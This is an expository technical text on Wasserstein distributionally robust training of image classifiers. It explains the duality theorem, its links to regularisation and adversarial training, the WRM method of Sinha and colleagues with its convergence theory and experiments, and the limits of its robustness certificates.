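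To stop the attacker from changing labels, Bai and colleagues set d to ‖x − x₀‖ if the two labels agree and to infinity if they differ. A Wasserstein ball of radius δ then contains every distribution that an attacker can produce by moving images while keeping the average of dᵖ at or below δᵖ. The norm determines how the attacker can spread a change over the pixels of one image, and the order p determines how they can spread the total change over the images.

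The phrase "Wasserstein adversarial examples" usually refers to attacks that use the Wasserstein distance to compare two images rather than two datasets, as in Wong, Schmidt and Kolter's *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019). The attack moves pixel brightness around within an image, and each image has its own budget. Shifting an object slightly is a small change by this measure, though it may alter many pixel values. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) found that the distance grows roughly in proportion to the size of several common image changes, while the ℓ2 distance doesn't. The attack is PGD with a different way of returning to the permitted set. The original version only approximated that step, and *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that this left much of the budget unused, which made the attack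 weaker than it could have been. A defence against these attacks also uses a per-input budget and has no special connection to Wasserstein DRO.

### The duality theorem

The attacker's problem over a Wasserstein ball looks far harder than the one in adversarial training. The attacker can split the weight of each image among any number of altered versions, and all the images draw on one budget. The duality theorem reduces the search over distributions to a search over one number, together with a separate problem for each image. Let c(z, z₀) be the transport cost, which is d(z, z₀)ᵖ for a ball of order p, and let C(P, Q) be the least average cost of moving P onto Q. For any radius ρ > 0,

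$$\max_{Q:\,C(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[L(\theta;z)] = \min_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{z_0\sim P}\Big[\max_z\big\{L(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}\Big]\Big\}$$

Here γ is a price per unit of transport cost. (Where no single best attack exists, each "max" means the value that attacks can approach.)

One half of the proof is short. For any γ ≥ 0 and any attack within the budget ρ, the attack's average loss equals the average of its loss minus γ times its transport cost, plus γ times its average transport cost. The first part is at most the average obtained by changing each image to maximise loss minus γ times transport cost. The second is at most γρ, because the attack is within the budget. The sum of these two bounds is therefore an upper bound on the attack's average loss for every γ, including the γ that makes the sum smallest.

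For the other half, *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) treats the worst-case loss as a function V(ρ) of the budget ρ. V never decreases as the budget grows, because a larger budget permits every attack that a smaller one does. It is also concave. Suppose one attack achieves V(0.1) with a budget of 0.1 and another achieves V(0.3) with a budget of 0.3. The attacker can split every image's weight in half and use one attack on each half. This uses a budget of 0.2 and achieves the average of the two losses, so V(0.2) is at least halfway between V(0.1) and V(0.3).

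A concave curve is the lower edge of all the straight lines that lie on or above it. The lowest such line with slope γ meets the vertical axis at the maximum of V(ρ) − γρ over all budgets ρ. This maximum is the most an attacker can gain with no budget limit but a penalty of γ per unit of budget used. Without a shared limit, perturbing one image leaves no less budget for the others, so the maximum splits into a separate problem for each image. Taking the lowest line at each budget gives the formula. The best γ is the slope of V at that budget, which is the extra loss the attacker gains per unit of added budget.

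The result can fail at ρ = 0. If all the data lie exactly on the edge of a region where the classifier is wrong, the error jumps from 0% at ρ = 0 to 100% for any ρ > 0.

Several groups proved the theorem under different conditions, which Zhang and colleagues compare. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn required a finite dataset, a cost given by a norm and a loss built from finitely many concave pieces. Blanchet and Murthy allowed any starting distribution and much more general costs and losses. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) restates their assumptions: at a jump, the cost must take the lower value and the loss the higher one, both of which favour the attacker. Blanchet and Murthy also allowed infinite costs, which are needed to forbid changes to labels or to pixels outside a fixed region. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization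 with Wasserstein Distance*, covered almost any loss for costs that are powers of a distance, and constructed distributions that come close to the worst case. Zhang and colleagues need only a technical condition that lets the attacker's separate choices for each point be combined into one plan.

The theorem removes the shared budget from the maximum over z, but for a neural network, finding that maximum still means searching a loss with many peaks. Training can either search for the right γ or fix it in advance, and fixing it gives the penalised form of the problem.

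### Linear models and regularisation

Linear models have an exact answer here too. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that, when the attacker can't change labels, Wasserstein DRO can reproduce regularisation, the common practice of adding a penalty on large weights to the training loss. For logistic regression with order p = 1, the worst-case loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ln\!\big(1+e^{-m_i}\big) + \delta\,\|w\|_*$$

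where mᵢ is the margin of example i and ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm of the weights. Moving an image by one unit lowers its margin by at most ‖w‖∗, and lowering a margin by one unit raises the logistic loss by less than 1. Moving the data an average distance of δ can therefore add no more than δ‖w‖∗ to the average loss.

The attacker can get arbitrarily close to this bound by moving a small amount of weight a long way. The linear classifier from the adversarial training example had a margin of 0.5, a loss of 0.47 and a dual norm of 3.5 under ℓ∞. A per-input budget of 0.1 raised its loss to 0.62. If that image is the whole dataset, an order-1 ball with δ = 0.1 allows a loss of up to 0.47 + 0.35 = 0.82. Moving 1% of the image's weight a distance of 10 gives an average loss of 0.81, because the moved weight has a margin of −34.5 and a loss of 34.5.

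But image pixels have to stay between 0 and 1, and under that constraint the formula is only an upper bound. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that the exact problem then becomes intractable, although a specialised algorithm can still tackle it. For images, some of the regularised loss's protection is therefore against impossible attacks, such as setting a pixel to 10.

Adversarial training and regularisation also differ in how they treat well-classified examples. When an example has a margin of 10, subtracting the 0.35 from that margin in adversarial training raises the loss by only about 0.00002, so the pressure to keep the weights small almost vanishes once every margin is large. The Wasserstein penalty does not depend on the margins, so it does not weaken as they grow.

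Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, connect the two methods for models that predict a number. The prediction is w·x, the loss is the squared difference from the true value y, and the attacker can change only x. For any order from 2 to ∞, they prove that the worst-case loss is

$$\max_{t}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|w\cdot x_i-y_i|+t_i\|w\|_*\big)^2 \quad\text{with } t_i\ge 0 \text{ and } \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^{\,p}\le\delta^p$$

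This is adversarial training in which each example has its own budget tᵢ and the attacker decides how to divide the total. With p = ∞, every tᵢ equals δ. With p = 2, the worst case simplifies to the square of

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2}+\delta\|w\|_*$$

If the attacker's changes have an ℓ∞ limit, minimising the worst-case loss is the same as the square-root Lasso, a regression method that tends to set many weights to zero. If the Wasserstein distance has order below 2, the worst-case loss is infinite, because the squared loss grows faster with distance than the transport cost does. Moving ever smaller amounts of probability mass ever further then raises the loss without limit.

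Suppose that two predictions are off by 1 and 7, and that δ = 0.5 and ‖w‖∗ = 1. The mean squared loss without an attack is 25. Perturbing each example by 0.5 raises it to 29.25. The order-2 attacker can raise it further, to 30.25, by perturbing the first example by 0.1 and the second by 0.7, because under a squared loss the attacker gains more from increasing the larger error. An attacker who only wants to cause misclassifications gains nothing from perturbing examples that are already misclassified, and would use the budget on correctly classified ones near the decision boundary.

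Stefansson and colleagues also find that the order has little effect on how fast the model learns. With a suitable radius, their bound on the average squared prediction error on the training inputs shrinks like 1/√n at every order from 2 to ∞. It shrinks like 1/n if only some of the weights matter and the inputs are not too strongly correlated. That radius doesn't depend on how noisy the data are, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate the noise. Simulations with orders 2, 3, 6 and ∞ matched these rates. The results are upper bounds for linear regression, though, so one order could still work better than another on particular datasets.

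The radius matters much more. Above a certain radius, the best model sets every weight to zero and ignores the input. If a model has more weights than training examples, it still fits the training data perfectly when the radius is small enough. The order-2 model typically does so up to a larger radius than an adversarially trained model.

### How the order changes the attacker

The link to adversarial training holds well beyond linear models. Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, prove that, for a fixed classifier and any order p,

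$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le\delta}L(\theta;x+r,y)\Big]\ \le\ \max_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q[L(\theta;x,y)]$$

and that the two sides are equal when p = ∞. The proof looks at what the per-input attacker does to the dataset. No image moves further than δ, so the average of the distances raised to the power p is at most δᵖ, and the altered dataset lies inside the ball. The Wasserstein attacker can therefore copy any per-input attack. With p = ∞, no weight may move further than δ anyway, so the Wasserstein attacker has nothing extra to gain.

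With a finite order, how much the attacker gains from sharing the budget between images depends on p. Suppose that a classifier gets four images right, that they lie 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0 from the decision boundary, and that an image counts as misclassified once it reaches the boundary. With δ = 0.2, the results are as follows:

| Order p | Total budget | Cost of moving the first three images | Error if the attacker may split an image's weight | Error if not |
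|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.01, 0.09, 0.16 | 59.4% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.0064 | 0.0001, 0.0081, 0.0256 | 44.4% | 25% |
| ∞ (per input) | 0.2 for each image | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 25% | 25% |

With p = 1, moving the first three images uses the whole budget of 0.8. With p = 2, moving the first two uses 0.10, which leaves 0.06 for the third, which needs 0.16. The attacker can therefore move 37.5% of the third image's weight (0.06/0.16), so the error is 2.375 out of 4, or 59.4%. Higher orders penalise long moves more heavily, so the error falls towards the per-input figure.

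The duality theorem gives the same answer for p = 2. With a penalty of γ = 1/0.16 = 6.25, the attacker's net gain is 1 − 0.0625 from misclassifying the first image, 1 − 0.5625 from the second and zero from the third. Moving the fourth would give a net loss, so the attacker leaves it unchanged. The average gain over the four images is 0.344, and adding γρ = 6.25 × 0.04 = 0.25 gives 0.594.

Splitting an image makes sense if each training image stands for many similar ones and the attacker alters only some of them. Staib and Jegelka, simplifying a result of Gao and Kleywegt, show that the attacker needs to split at most one training image. Splitting it can change the error by several percentage points in a dataset of four images, but by at most 0.002 percentage points in a dataset of 50,000. For large datasets, the attacker's problem is therefore almost the same as choosing one altered version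 of each image under a shared budget.

Transport costs can also describe attackers between these cases. Birrell and Shen write the per-input budget as a transport cost that is zero for a change of up to ε and infinite beyond it. In a softer version, the cost rises gradually beyond ε, so an image can leave its norm ball if an especially damaging change lies just outside. They also study sets of distributions that let the attacker both reweight and move the data, which concentrates training on the hardest altered images.

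Training against a stronger attacker does not necessarily make a classifier better against a weaker one. The inequality guarantees only that the per-input loss is no higher than the worst-case loss over the Wasserstein ball. Adversarial training minimises the per-input loss directly, so if both methods solved their problems exactly, Wasserstein training could at best match it on the training data. In Staib and Jegelka's tests on MNIST, ordinary multi-step adversarial training had the lowest error under a per-input attack, ahead of all the Wasserstein methods.

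Wasserstein training might instead help on new data. Staib and Jegelka note that if the true distribution lies within δ₁ of the training data, training with a radius of δ₁ + δ₂ covers every per-input attack of size δ₂ on the true distribution. For images, it is hard to find a useful value for δ₁. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues cite a general result that the distance between the training data and the true distribution shrinks like N^(−1/(n+1)) for N examples with n features each. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so halving the distance at that rate would take 2³⁰⁷³ times as many images. The distance may shrink faster for real photographs, which are far from arbitrary lists of numbers, but the general result gives no useful radius.

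The shared budget also complicates training, because the limit applies to the whole dataset but each training step handles perhaps 128 images. Staib and Jegelka's algorithm stores a separate budget for every training image and redistributes the budgets within each batch. When Staib and Jegelka raised p, the budgets clustered around the common value of 0.1, as the theory predicts. Training can instead fix the penalty weight γ, so that the attacker can treat each image separately.

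## Training against a penalised Wasserstein attacker

Sinha and colleagues proposed WRM in 2017 as a form of adversarial training with provable guarantees. It fixes the penalty weight γ in advance. The guarantees require a smooth loss and a high γ, which keeps the attacker's changes small. Against larger attacks, WRM has no guarantee and did worse than some other methods.

Sinha and colleagues presented the work as a talk at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The results below come from version 4 of the arXiv paper, which has three authors. In a later version, they added bounds on the smoothness of neural networks, larger-scale classification tests and a fourth author, Riccardo Volpi.

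### Replacing the radius with a price

Training over a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ means finding the right γ for that radius. For a neural network this is generally intractable, because a large radius can require a γ so low that the attacker's problem has many peaks. Sinha and colleagues therefore give up choosing the radius. They choose γ and minimise the average of the robust surrogate

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;\,z_0)=\max_z\big\{L(\theta;\,z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

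where z₀ is a labelled training image and z is an altered version of it. The surrogate is never lower than the ordinary loss, because the attacker can leave the image alone at no cost. In most of their experiments, the transport cost c is the squared ℓ2 distance between the two images, or infinity if the labels differ.

Training now determines the radius. Suppose that, for the trained classifier, the attacker's best changes to three images have ℓ2 sizes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Their squares average 0.137, so the attack lies on the edge of a ball with ρ = 0.137. By the duality theorem, no other attack in that ball does more damage to this classifier. Anyone who needs a particular radius has to train with several values of γ and see which gives the closest radius.

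### A one-dimensional example

Let the data point be a single number, with a loss of z²/2 and a transport cost of (z − z₀)²/2. The point starts at z₀ = 1, where the loss is 0.5. With γ = 2, the attacker maximises

$$\frac{z^2}{2}-(z-1)^2$$

The slope of this function is 2 − z, so it peaks at z = 2. The loss there is 2 and the penalty is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the surrogate is 2 − 1 = 1, twice the original loss.

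For any γ above 1, the attacker moves the point to γ/(γ − 1), and the surrogate is γ/(2(γ − 1)):

| γ | Attacker's z | Loss at z | Transport cost | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 60.5 | 50 | 5.5 |

As γ falls towards 1, the attacker moves the point further. At γ = 1 the squared terms cancel and leave z − 0.5, which has no maximum. The surrogate for an image remains finite even then, because pixel values are limited to between 0 and 1.

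### Why a high price leaves a single peak

The threshold of 1 in the example comes from the curvature of the loss. Let K be the most that the loss's gradient with respect to the image can change per unit of change in the image. The loss then curves upwards by at most K in any direction. Half the squared ℓ2 distance curves upwards by exactly 1 in every direction, so subtracting γ times that cost leaves a function f whose upward curvature is at most K − γ. If γ is greater than K, this is negative and f is strongly concave. For any two images z and z′,

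$$f(z')\ \le\ f(z)+\nabla f(z)\cdot(z'-z)-\frac{\gamma-K}{2}\,\|z'-z\|_2^2$$

The gradient is zero at a peak z, so the middle term vanishes and every other image has a lower value, which means there can be only one peak. The loss z²/2 has K = 1, so the example fails at γ = 1. If the cost is the full squared distance, the penalty curves twice as much and γ only has to exceed K/2.

The same curvature limits how far the attacker will go, so the guarantee is best suited to small changes, whatever the network. If g is the gradient of the loss at the original image, strong concavity keeps the best altered image within ‖g‖₂/(γ − K) of the original. In the one-dimensional example with γ = 2, this limit is 1/(2 − 1) = 1, exactly the distance the attacker moves. In the earlier example with the loss sin z and a penalty of γz², strong concavity requires γ above 0.5, so an attacker who starts at 0 moves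 less than 0.74.

When γ is very high, the attacker stays so close to the original image that the loss is almost a straight line over the whole move. The best change is then about g/γ, and

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;\,z_0)\ \approx\ L(\theta;\,z_0)+\frac{\|g\|_2^2}{2\gamma}$$

In the example, this gives 0.6 at γ = 5, close to the true 0.625, but only 0.75 at γ = 2, where the true value is 1. WRM with a high γ is therefore similar to ordinary training with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. Sinha and colleagues credit this connection to later work.

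The approximation also shows how WRM differs from training with a per-input budget. Under a small ℓ2 budget of ε, the loss on an image rises by about ε‖g‖₂, so doubling the gradient doubles the increase in loss, whereas under WRM it quadruples the increase. The WRM attacker makes large changes to images where the loss is steep and barely changes those that the network classifies correctly with high confidence, because cross-entropy is almost flat there.

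### The algorithm

WRM training runs as follows:

1. Choose γ, the starting parameters θ and the step sizes.
2. Draw a training example z₀.
3. Hold θ fixed, start at z₀ and take gradient steps that increase L(θ; z) − γc(z, z₀). Call the result ẑ.
4. Hold ẑ fixed and use the gradient of L(θ; ẑ) to update θ, as in ordinary training. If θ has to stay within a permitted set, return it to the nearest permitted value.
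5. Go back to the second step, and stop after T updates.

Only the third step differs much from PGD training. When the cost is the squared ℓ2 distance, each step of size η changes the altered image x to

$$x+\eta\,\big(g(x)-2\gamma(x-x_0)\big)$$

where g(x) is the gradient of the loss at x. The term with γ pulls the image back towards the original, and the pull gets stronger with distance. PGD has no such pull inside the norm ball.

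In the one-dimensional example with γ = 2 and a step size of 0.5, the search starts at 1 and moves to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the peak at 2. Each step halves the remaining distance, so after 15 steps the search is within 0.00004 of the peak. With γ = 1.1 and the same step size, each step removes only 5% of the remaining distance, and after 15 steps the search has reached 6.4, while the peak is at 11. Longer steps would fix this in one dimension, but an image has many directions with different curvatures, and a step that suits the flattest direction may overshoot in the steepest.

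Strong concavity leaves a single best attack, so Danskin's theorem justifies the update of θ in the fourth step. It also rules out the counterexample of Latorre and colleagues, in which a training step against one attack increased the loss from another, equally strong attack. The inner search stops slightly short of the maximum, but the resulting gradient error is small if γ is well above K.

Sinha and colleagues found that a simple implementation of WRM took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

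### The convergence theorem

The convergence theorem covers losses that are smooth in both the image and the parameters. Let A be the most that the loss's gradient with respect to θ can change per unit of change in θ. Let B limit the cross effects: how fast the gradient with respect to θ changes with the image, and how fast the gradient with respect to the image changes with θ. The surrogate's gradient with respect to θ then changes at a rate of at most

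$$S=A+\frac{B^2}{\gamma-K}$$

The extra term arises because the attacker responds to every change in θ. When γ is just above K, a small change in θ can move the worst-case image far, so the surrogate's gradient can change abruptly.

Let F(θ) be the average surrogate over the distribution that supplies the training examples, and let τ be the most by which each inner search falls short of its maximum. With a suitable constant step size, Sinha and colleagues prove that

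$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|_2^2\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{\frac{8S\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2B^2\tau}{\gamma-K}$$

where Δ is the gap between the starting value of F and its lowest possible value, and σ² limits how much the gradient varies from one example to another. The left-hand side is the average squared length of the gradient of F during training, which is zero only if training has settled at points where F is flat.

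The square-root term shrinks like 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many updates. Ordinary training on a smooth non-convex loss has the same rate. The term with τ does not shrink with more updates, and only a more accurate inner search reduces it.

Suppose that A = 10, B = 5 and K = 4. With γ = 9, S is 15 and the term with τ is 10τ. With γ = 4.1, S rises to 260 and the term with τ to 500τ. Training with γ = 4.1 would therefore need about 17 times as many updates to make the square-root term as small as it is with γ = 9, and inner searches 50 times as accurate to do the same for the term with τ.

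A flat point of F need not be its minimum, so the theorem does not guarantee that training produces a robust classifier. K is also usually unknown for a neural network, because it depends on weights that change during training. Sinha and colleagues suggest an approximate test that computes the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at every training image. This gives the curvature at those images, but the curvature could be higher at the altered images the attacker reaches.

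### ReLU networks and smooth activations

A network with ReLU functions may have no finite K. Suppose the loss is max(z, 0), which has the same corner as a ReLU, and the attacker starts at z = −0.1 with a penalty of γ times half the squared distance moved, where γ = 4. The loss is flat at the starting point, so a gradient search stays there and gains nothing. But moving to z = 0.15 would give the attacker a loss of 0.15 for a penalty of 0.125, a net gain of 0.025. Raising γ doesn't remove the problem, because for any positive γ, a starting point between −1/γ and 0 gives the penalised loss two peaks, one at the starting point and another on the far side of the corner.

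The exponential linear unit (ELU) rounds off this corner. It equals z for positive inputs and eᶻ − 1 for negative ones, so its slope rises gradually to 1 instead of jumping from 0 to 1. If the loss in the example has this shape, K is 1 and a γ of 4 is high enough to guarantee a single peak. The slope at −0.1 is about 0.9, so the search climbs to the peak at 0.15.

Sinha and colleagues also prove that finding the worst change to an image is NP-hard for ReLU networks when each pixel can change only within fixed limits, as in an ℓ∞ attack. Their proof builds on work by Katz and colleagues, who showed that a ReLU network can encode any instance of 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three variables. A method that quickly found the exact worst change for every ReLU network could therefore solve every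 3-SAT problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The proof shows that some ReLU networks are hard to attack exactly, but it does not show this for a typical trained one. It also assumes a strict limit on the change to each pixel, whereas WRM penalises changes instead. Switching to smooth functions does not make every attack easy either. A smooth function can approximate a ReLU's corner arbitrarily closely, but its gradient then changes very quickly, so K is large and γ has to be large too. The attacker's problem becomes easy for a smooth network once γ is large enough, while for a ReLU network there may be no such γ. Sinha and colleagues conclude that smooth networks may be preferable when robustness must be guaranteed.

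### Tests on artificial data and handwritten digits

To see how this difference affects a classifier, they trained tiny networks on points in a plane. Points near the centre belonged to one class and points further out to the other, with an empty ring between them. The inner class held about 70% of the points, so a robust boundary should lie towards the outside of the ring, where fewer points can cross it. They compared WRM at γ = 2 with ordinary training and one-step ℓ2 adversarial training, and set the one-step method's ε to the square root of WRM's radius.

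WRM pushed the boundary further out than the other methods with both ReLU and ELU activations. Its boundary was also symmetrical with ELU, for which γ = 2 made the attacker's problem strongly concave over the training data. It was lopsided with ReLU, like the boundaries from the other two methods. This matches the theory's prediction, but the networks had only six hidden units each, and the comparison did not include multi-step adversarial training.

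For the MNIST tests, Sinha and colleagues used a network with three convolutional layers and ELU activations, and set γ to 0.04 times the average ℓ2 length of an image, or about 0.37. With this γ, a change of ℓ2 size 1 incurs a penalty of 0.37 units of loss, and a change of size 2 incurs 1.47. The attacker's problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, so the condition for the guarantee failed for the other 2%. All the multi-step methods took 15 steps, and the competing methods again used an ε equal to the square root of WRM's radius.

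Every network classified at least 99% of clean test images correctly. Under PGD attacks in both the ℓ2 and the ℓ∞ norm, every adversarially trained network made fewer errors than the ordinary one, and the one trained with WRM made the fewest. The pattern was the same under one-step attacks and another multi-step attack.

WRM's network also had the flattest loss around the test images. When the researchers attacked all the networks with the same penalty on distance, the average squared distance the attacker moved the images differed by orders of magnitude between training methods and was smallest for WRM. This fits the approximation above, in which WRM penalises large gradients.

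A flat loss can also be a sign of gradient masking, and every attack in these tests followed the gradient. Some evidence suggests that WRM's robustness was real. The researchers lowered the penalty on the attacker's perturbations until each network misclassified a digit, then looked at the altered images. The images that fooled the WRM network consistently resembled the digit it now predicted, while this happened much less often with the other networks. An attack that had stalled on masked gradients would be unlikely to produce a convincing new digit. An attack that doesn't use gradients would have been a more direct test.

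They also trained WRM networks with several different penalties and attacked them all using the same fixed penalty. Performance declined gradually when the attack penalty was lower than the training penalty. Lowering the training penalty made the networks more robust, but each reduction helped less than the last.

### Balancing a pole

Sinha and colleagues also applied WRM to cart-pole, a simulated task in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The program learned by Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state and improves the estimates after every move. In the WRM version, an attacker replaces the state ŝ that follows each move with a nearby state that has a lower reward:

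$$s=\arg\min_{s'}\big\{r(s')+\gamma\,c(s',\hat s)\big\}$$

The reward r depends only on the pole's angle and falls as the pole tilts, so in effect the attacker tips the pole a little further after each move. (The general version of the attack also lowers the estimated future reward, but the researchers left that term out here.)

They then changed the simulation's physics. They doubled or halved the pole's mass and length, and made gravity five times stronger or weaker. The table gives the average number of steps before an episode ended, over 1,000 trials with a maximum of 400 steps each:

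| Environment | Ordinary training | WRM |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Light pole, long pole or weak gravity | 400.0 | 400.0 |
| Heavy pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Short pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Strong gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

The standard errors are below 5 steps, so chance can't explain the large gains in the harder environments. WRM also learned faster in the original environment, perhaps because the attacks made the program explore more. The researchers compared WRM only with ordinary training, arguing that the Wasserstein radius changes with the program's behaviour, so the rival methods have no matching ε. The gains show that some robust training helps here, but another robust method might have done as well.

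### Larger attacks and other norms

According to Packt Hub's *Certifiable Distributional Robustness with Applying Principled Adversarial Training*, ICLR's reviewers gave the paper 27 points out of 30 but criticised inaccurate claims and missing baselines. In the abstract, Sinha and colleagues claim that WRM matches or outperforms heuristic methods for imperceptible changes. But in the introduction they claim to match or achieve the state of the art on a variety of attacks, without restricting the claim to imperceptible changes.

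Their additional experiments support only the narrower claim. When they halved γ on MNIST to about 0.18, the attacker's problem lost strong concavity on more than 10% of the images, and the differences between the training methods became less clear. They acknowledge that WRM is then a heuristic like the other methods, and that training systems to be certifiably secure against large changes remains an open problem.

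The main MNIST comparison uses only baselines trained against ℓ2 attacks, although PGD training usually defends against ℓ∞ attacks. Sinha and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a realistic attacker would often concentrate on the most influential pixels instead of changing all of them equally. They also compare WRM with baselines trained against ℓ∞ attacks, setting ε for each to the average, over the training images, of the largest change that WRM's attacker made to any pixel.

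At a small training budget, WRM matched the ℓ∞ methods. At a larger one, it made fewer errors on clean images and under imperceptible attacks in both norms, but more errors under large attacks, especially in the ℓ∞ norm. WRM's ℓ2 penalty may explain part of this weakness. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 is a modest ℓ∞ change, but its ℓ2 size is 2.8. At γ = 0.18, WRM's attacker would incur a penalty of about 1.4 units of loss for this change, so it would seldom make it during training. In Staib and Jegelka's MNIST tests, ordinary multi-step adversarial training beat all the Wasserstein methods under a per-input attack, which also suggests that WRM's advantage is narrow.

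Using the squared ℓ∞ distance as the transport cost would address the mismatch but break the guarantee. That cost depends only on the pixel with the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.3 and 0.1, the attacker can raise the smaller change to 0.2 without increasing the penalty. The penalty adds no curvature in that direction, so no value of γ can guarantee a single peak.

Sinha and colleagues propose a heuristic for this case. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the loss and then limits every pixel's total change to a common cap. With γ = 5, a step size of 0.1 and three pixels whose changes after the gradient step are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, the best cap is about 0.23. This reduces the two larger changes to 0.23 and leaves the smallest alone. PGD caps the changes at a fixed ε, whereas this cap depends on the penalty γ and on the changes themselves. On MNIST, the heuristic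 performed much like the ℓ2 version of WRM, doing well against small attacks but worse than its rivals against large ones.

Sinha and colleagues doubt that ℓ∞ defences provide much security against large changes. A large ℓ∞ attack can make an image unreadable even to people, so no classifier can be expected to label it correctly. Under an ℓ1 limit, an attacker can concentrate a large change on a critical region and leave the rest of the image intact.

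## What a Wasserstein certificate guarantees

WRM's certificate is an upper bound on the average loss that any attack within a given transport budget can cause. It follows from the duality theorem, and specifically from the half with the short proof: for any γ, no attack within a budget of ρ can raise the average loss above γρ plus the average surrogate. This is true of the distribution that the data come from, P_true, as well as of the training images. Since nobody can compute an average over P_true, Sinha and colleagues average over the training data P instead and add a term sₙ for the error this introduces:

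$$\max_{Q:\,C(P_{\text{true}},Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[L(\theta;z)]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{z_0\sim P}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)\big]+s_n$$

With high probability over the choice of training images, the bound holds for every θ, ρ and γ at once. It therefore covers any classifier with a bounded loss, whatever the training method. WRM training lowers the bound because it minimises the average surrogate.

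### Where the bound is tight

Without sₙ, the certificate is a straight line in ρ with slope γ. The true worst-case loss on the training images is a concave curve that never rises above this line, and the two touch at the radius the attacker reaches when the penalty is γ. If the attacker's best altered images have an average loss of 0.30 and an average transport cost of 0.05, the average surrogate is 0.30 − 0.05γ, and the certificate at ρ = 0.05 is exactly 0.30. The attack stays within that radius and causes an average loss of 0.30, so no smaller bound would be correct.

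The one-dimensional example used for WRM had a single data point at 1, a loss of z²/2 and a transport cost of (z − 1)²/2. Its worst-case loss is (1 + √(2ρ))²/2, which makes it easy to compare with certificates at different prices:

| Radius ρ | True worst-case loss | Certificate, γ = 3 | Certificate, γ = 2 | Certificate, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.25 |
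| 2 | 4.5 | 6.75 | 5 | 4.5 |

Each value of the penalty γ gives the exact worst-case expected loss at one radius and an overestimate at the others. Because the theorem holds for all γ simultaneously, a tester can compute the certificate at several values of γ and keep the lowest bound for the chosen radius.

Sinha and colleagues plotted the certificate, without sₙ, for their artificial data and for MNIST. At radii near the one reached in training, it was very close to the worst-case loss they measured on test data, and it was still a valid bound at other radii.

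### Why the search must find the highest peak

To compute the certificate, the tester runs WRM's inner search on every image and averages the surrogates it finds.

The result is a certificate only if each search finds the true maximum. A search that stops at a lower peak underestimates the surrogate, so the resulting bound may be too low. In the earlier ReLU example, the loss is max(z, 0), the data point is at −0.1 and γ is 4. The gradient search stays at −0.1 and reports a surrogate of 0, so the supposed certificate at ρ = 0.03125 is 4 × 0.03125 = 0.125. But an attacker with that budget can move the point to 0.15, where the loss is 0.15.

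Strong concavity rules this out and limits the error from stopping the search early. Suppose the transport cost is half the squared distance, and the search stops at a point where the gradient of the penalised loss has length g. The penalised loss at that point is then at most g²/(2(γ − K)) below its maximum, where K is the curvature limit of the loss. With γ − K = 1 and g = 0.01, the error is at most 0.00005.

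The published MNIST curve is therefore a proven bound only if the searches also reached the global maximum for the 2% of training images where the objective is not strongly concave.

### From average loss to errors

The certificate bounds the average loss, so it only indirectly limits the share of images an attacker can get misclassified. When a classifier mislabels an image, it gives some other label at least as high a probability as the correct one, so the correct label's probability is at most 0.5. The cross-entropy loss on that image is then at least ln 2, or about 0.693. If the average loss is at most ℓ, the error rate is therefore at most ℓ/ln 2.

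A certified loss of 0.1 allows an error rate of up to 14.4%. The error rate reaches this limit only if the model gives the correct label a probability of exactly 0.5 on every misclassified image and has zero loss on all the others, so the real rate is probably lower. But the certificate doesn't guarantee a lower rate, and a certified loss of 0.693 or more doesn't limit the error rate.

This limits the useful radius. With the MNIST penalty of γ ≈ 0.37, the term γρ alone reaches ln 2 at ρ = 1.9. This value of ρ corresponds to a typical ℓ2 change of about 1.4, for images with an average ℓ2 norm of 9.2. A smaller γ would allow a larger radius, but strong concavity would then fail on more images.

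A bound on the average also does not protect any particular image. With 10,000 digits and ρ = 0.1, the attacker has a total squared ℓ2 budget of 1,000 and may use it all on one digit. That allows an ℓ2 change of up to 31.6, while the largest possible distance between two MNIST images is 28. The attacker can therefore replace any one digit with any other image, and the certificate still holds.

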